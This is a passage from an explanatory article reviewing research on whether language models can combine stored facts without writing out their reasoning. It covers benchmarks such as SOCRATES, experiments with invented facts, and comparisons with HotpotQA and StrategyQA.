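To avoid this, Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of well-known facts that people rarely mention together, such as a person's birth year and the city that hosted that year's Winter Olympics. They built about 100,000 candidate questions from Wikidata, then searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They named the remaining set of 7,232 questions SOCRATES.

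The companies behind most leading models don't publish their training data, so the filter is approximate. As a check, the researchers searched the whole web with Google, and the strongest results held up on the questions that passed this stricter test.

### Countries and years

The table shows latent composability for the two best of the 41 models and the number of questions of each type in the full set.

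| | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |
| Questions in the set | 7,232 | 166 | 6,975 |

About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, so the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on year questions. More than half of the questions ask who won some prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a person was born. GPT-4o would have averaged about 45% on a set with equal numbers of country and year questions, so neither 8% nor 45% is a general rate at which models combine facts.

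Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better on countries because facts about a country often appear together, or already combined, in training data. An experiment on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, fits the difference in scores. The researchers copied the model's internal state at a phrase like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then named the bridge entity, which it did more often for countries than for years.

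GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps, and there were almost no questions that it got right without them but wrong with them. Larger models were much better than smaller ones at combining facts in writing, but only slightly better at combining them without writing out the steps.

Without filtering, scores on a second set with nearly the same mix of questions were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also checked the questions from the 2023 study by Press's team and found that in 85% of them, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. This doesn't prove that a model used the connection, but much of what Press's team counted as combining facts could have been association.

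OLMo 7B's training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that a question's subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Among 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point in training and seemed not to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some stage. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before the combined answer, which is the order expected of a model that combines facts.

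### Invented people

Another way to rule out memorized answers is to make up the facts. Balesni and colleagues trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts like Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

They wrote 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the models were tested on the combined questions.

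All four models learned the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. There was no sign of partial success either: in the two models where we could measure it, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another question.

Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to fix this in Llama 3, and neither helped. They trained the first fact of each pair into the early layers and the second into later ones, so that the model would retrieve them in a usable order. Separately, they rewarded it for representing the bridge entity partway through the network.

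The models did better when related facts appeared together. Llama 3 could answer some of the combined questions if the two facts had been in the same training document or if the prompt contained them. Success after training on a shared document is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions Russ and later Showing.

### One invented fact and one real one

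Balesni and colleagues also linked invented people to real things. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favorite language. The model may already have known that Martin Odersky created Scala.

Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented ones more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without written steps. If it succeeded only where it knew the real fact, it combined the two facts in roughly 31% of those cases (20 / 65).

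No web page links this woman to Odersky, so the model can't have memorized the answer or learned the association. Random guessing doesn't explain the result either, since scores were well above chance. The names may have given away some answers, though. The paper gives Finland as an example birth country for Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. If the names often matched the countries, the model could have guessed some of the countries, but a surname gives no clue about programming languages.

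The result therefore shows that models can combine facts latently, even though they fail when both facts are invented. That failure shows that a model can recall two facts perfectly and still not be able to use them together. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the name Hay as an answer but not to use it as the starting point for another fact. They leave open why one real fact makes such a difference.

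### Learning the facts from the start

The models might have failed to combine the invented facts because they learned them late, in a short extra round of training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*) tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy in the set. The models recalled single facts about 97% of the time, but they correctly answered questions such as "When was this person's friend born?" about 1% of the time.

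For some of the people, the researchers added text that combined two facts, in nine formats. With the best format, the models then correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about people in this group who were left out of the later question training. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, the score stayed at 1% or 2% with every format. Some of the 76% may be recall, since the added text had already combined facts about the same people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.

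The models had at most 774 million parameters. The researchers acknowledge that large models might learn from ordinary web text, which often mentions related facts together, what these models did not learn from the invented biographies. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues also trained small models from scratch and found that they could learn latent reasoning over two to four hops, but that the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

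### Facts in the prompt

A model may fail to combine facts even when they are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

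The models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the year directly. On the two-hop version, only the standard transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly beat guessing, scoring about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The researchers infer that comparisons among such models on ordinary benchmarks involve almost no two-hop reasoning, whatever the benchmark is meant to test. This inference applies to models that answer without written steps. Llama 3 8B did somewhat better in the test by Balesni and colleagues, perhaps because it was trained on far more text.

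A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly without written steps when researchers gave it a table of every possible fact for each hop and repeated the problem several times.

### Newer models and unrelated facts

That result comes from a January 2026 study whose main test was harder because the models had to supply the facts themselves. One two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

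Probably nobody has written about Tesla and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answer by association. The study also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and it applied the same rule to the intermediate answers. It left out phrases like "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

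| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but processing them gives a model more computation before it has to answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. In 2022, adding a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's performance on GSM8K.

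The study checked the single facts on only one model, Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of them. Yang's scores are limited to facts that each model knew, but this study's are not, so GPT-4 may have scored low partly because it did not know some of the facts. Scores also depend on which facts are chosen. On two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

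Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so the study forced an immediate answer by writing the start of the reply and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. The model could still have used hidden reasoning, but its failure on four-hop questions is evidence against that. The study put the chance of a serious overestimate at slightly under 10%.

Models were much better at recalling two facts side by side than at using one to find the other. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but only 7.3% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0% on the same two tasks.

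Later models can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions and asked two OpenAI models each one at least 20 times, instructing them to answer immediately. Four of the questions end with the same three steps. The model has to identify the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. The questions differ in how they identify the capital.

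| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably comes from the extra hop, not a missing fact. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. These are rough figures from a few handmade questions, with no separate test of each fact. Repeating a question 50 times doesn't show how the model would do on similar questions.

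Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it processes text through the same layers more than once, which would let it retrieve a fact stored in a layer it had already passed. OpenAI credits greater overall intelligence. Either way, results from 2024 are a poor guide to what the best models can now do without writing out their steps.

### Compared with HotpotQA and StrategyQA scores

A high score on SOCRATES is better evidence that a model combined facts than a high score on HotpotQA. Most HotpotQA questions come from pairs of linked Wikipedia articles, so the subject and the answer often appear together. For the Mother Love Bone question, for example, the paragraph on *Return to Olympus* mentions both the band and the answer, Malfunkshun, so the filter that Yang and colleagues used would have removed the question.

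A low HotpotQA score without the paragraphs could mean that a model doesn't know the facts. SOCRATES rules out this explanation because the model has already stated both facts. But GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES is for direct answers, so it would be a very poor prediction of how often the model can combine two facts when it can write out its reasoning. Most people use models that can do this.

None of these tests covers the main difficulty of StrategyQA, which is working out what facts are needed. The Johansson sentence names both hops, so it is what Geva and colleagues call an explicit question. A model could combine such facts perfectly and still fail to compare dates when asked whether Aristotle used a laptop.

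The Aristotle question also differs from a chain because its two dates can be recalled in parallel and then compared, like the two numbers in the addition test. It may therefore be easier for models than a chain of the same length. HotpotQA's comparison questions are similar. Yang and colleagues left out comparisons because guessing is hard to rule out when there are only two possible answers.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of recall and of reasoning in a model's internal activity. Accuracy scores can't separate the two. But they describe these signs as patterns associated with a task, not as proof of how the model reached an answer.

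Researchers could apply part of the stricter design to StrategyQA, because each question comes with a decomposition into steps. They could ask a model each step on its own and score the full question only where it got every step right. The remaining errors would come from choosing the wrong facts, failing to combine the right ones, or a faulty reference answer. To separate the first two causes, they could also ask each question in its explicit form, such as whether Aristotle was alive when the laptop was invented.
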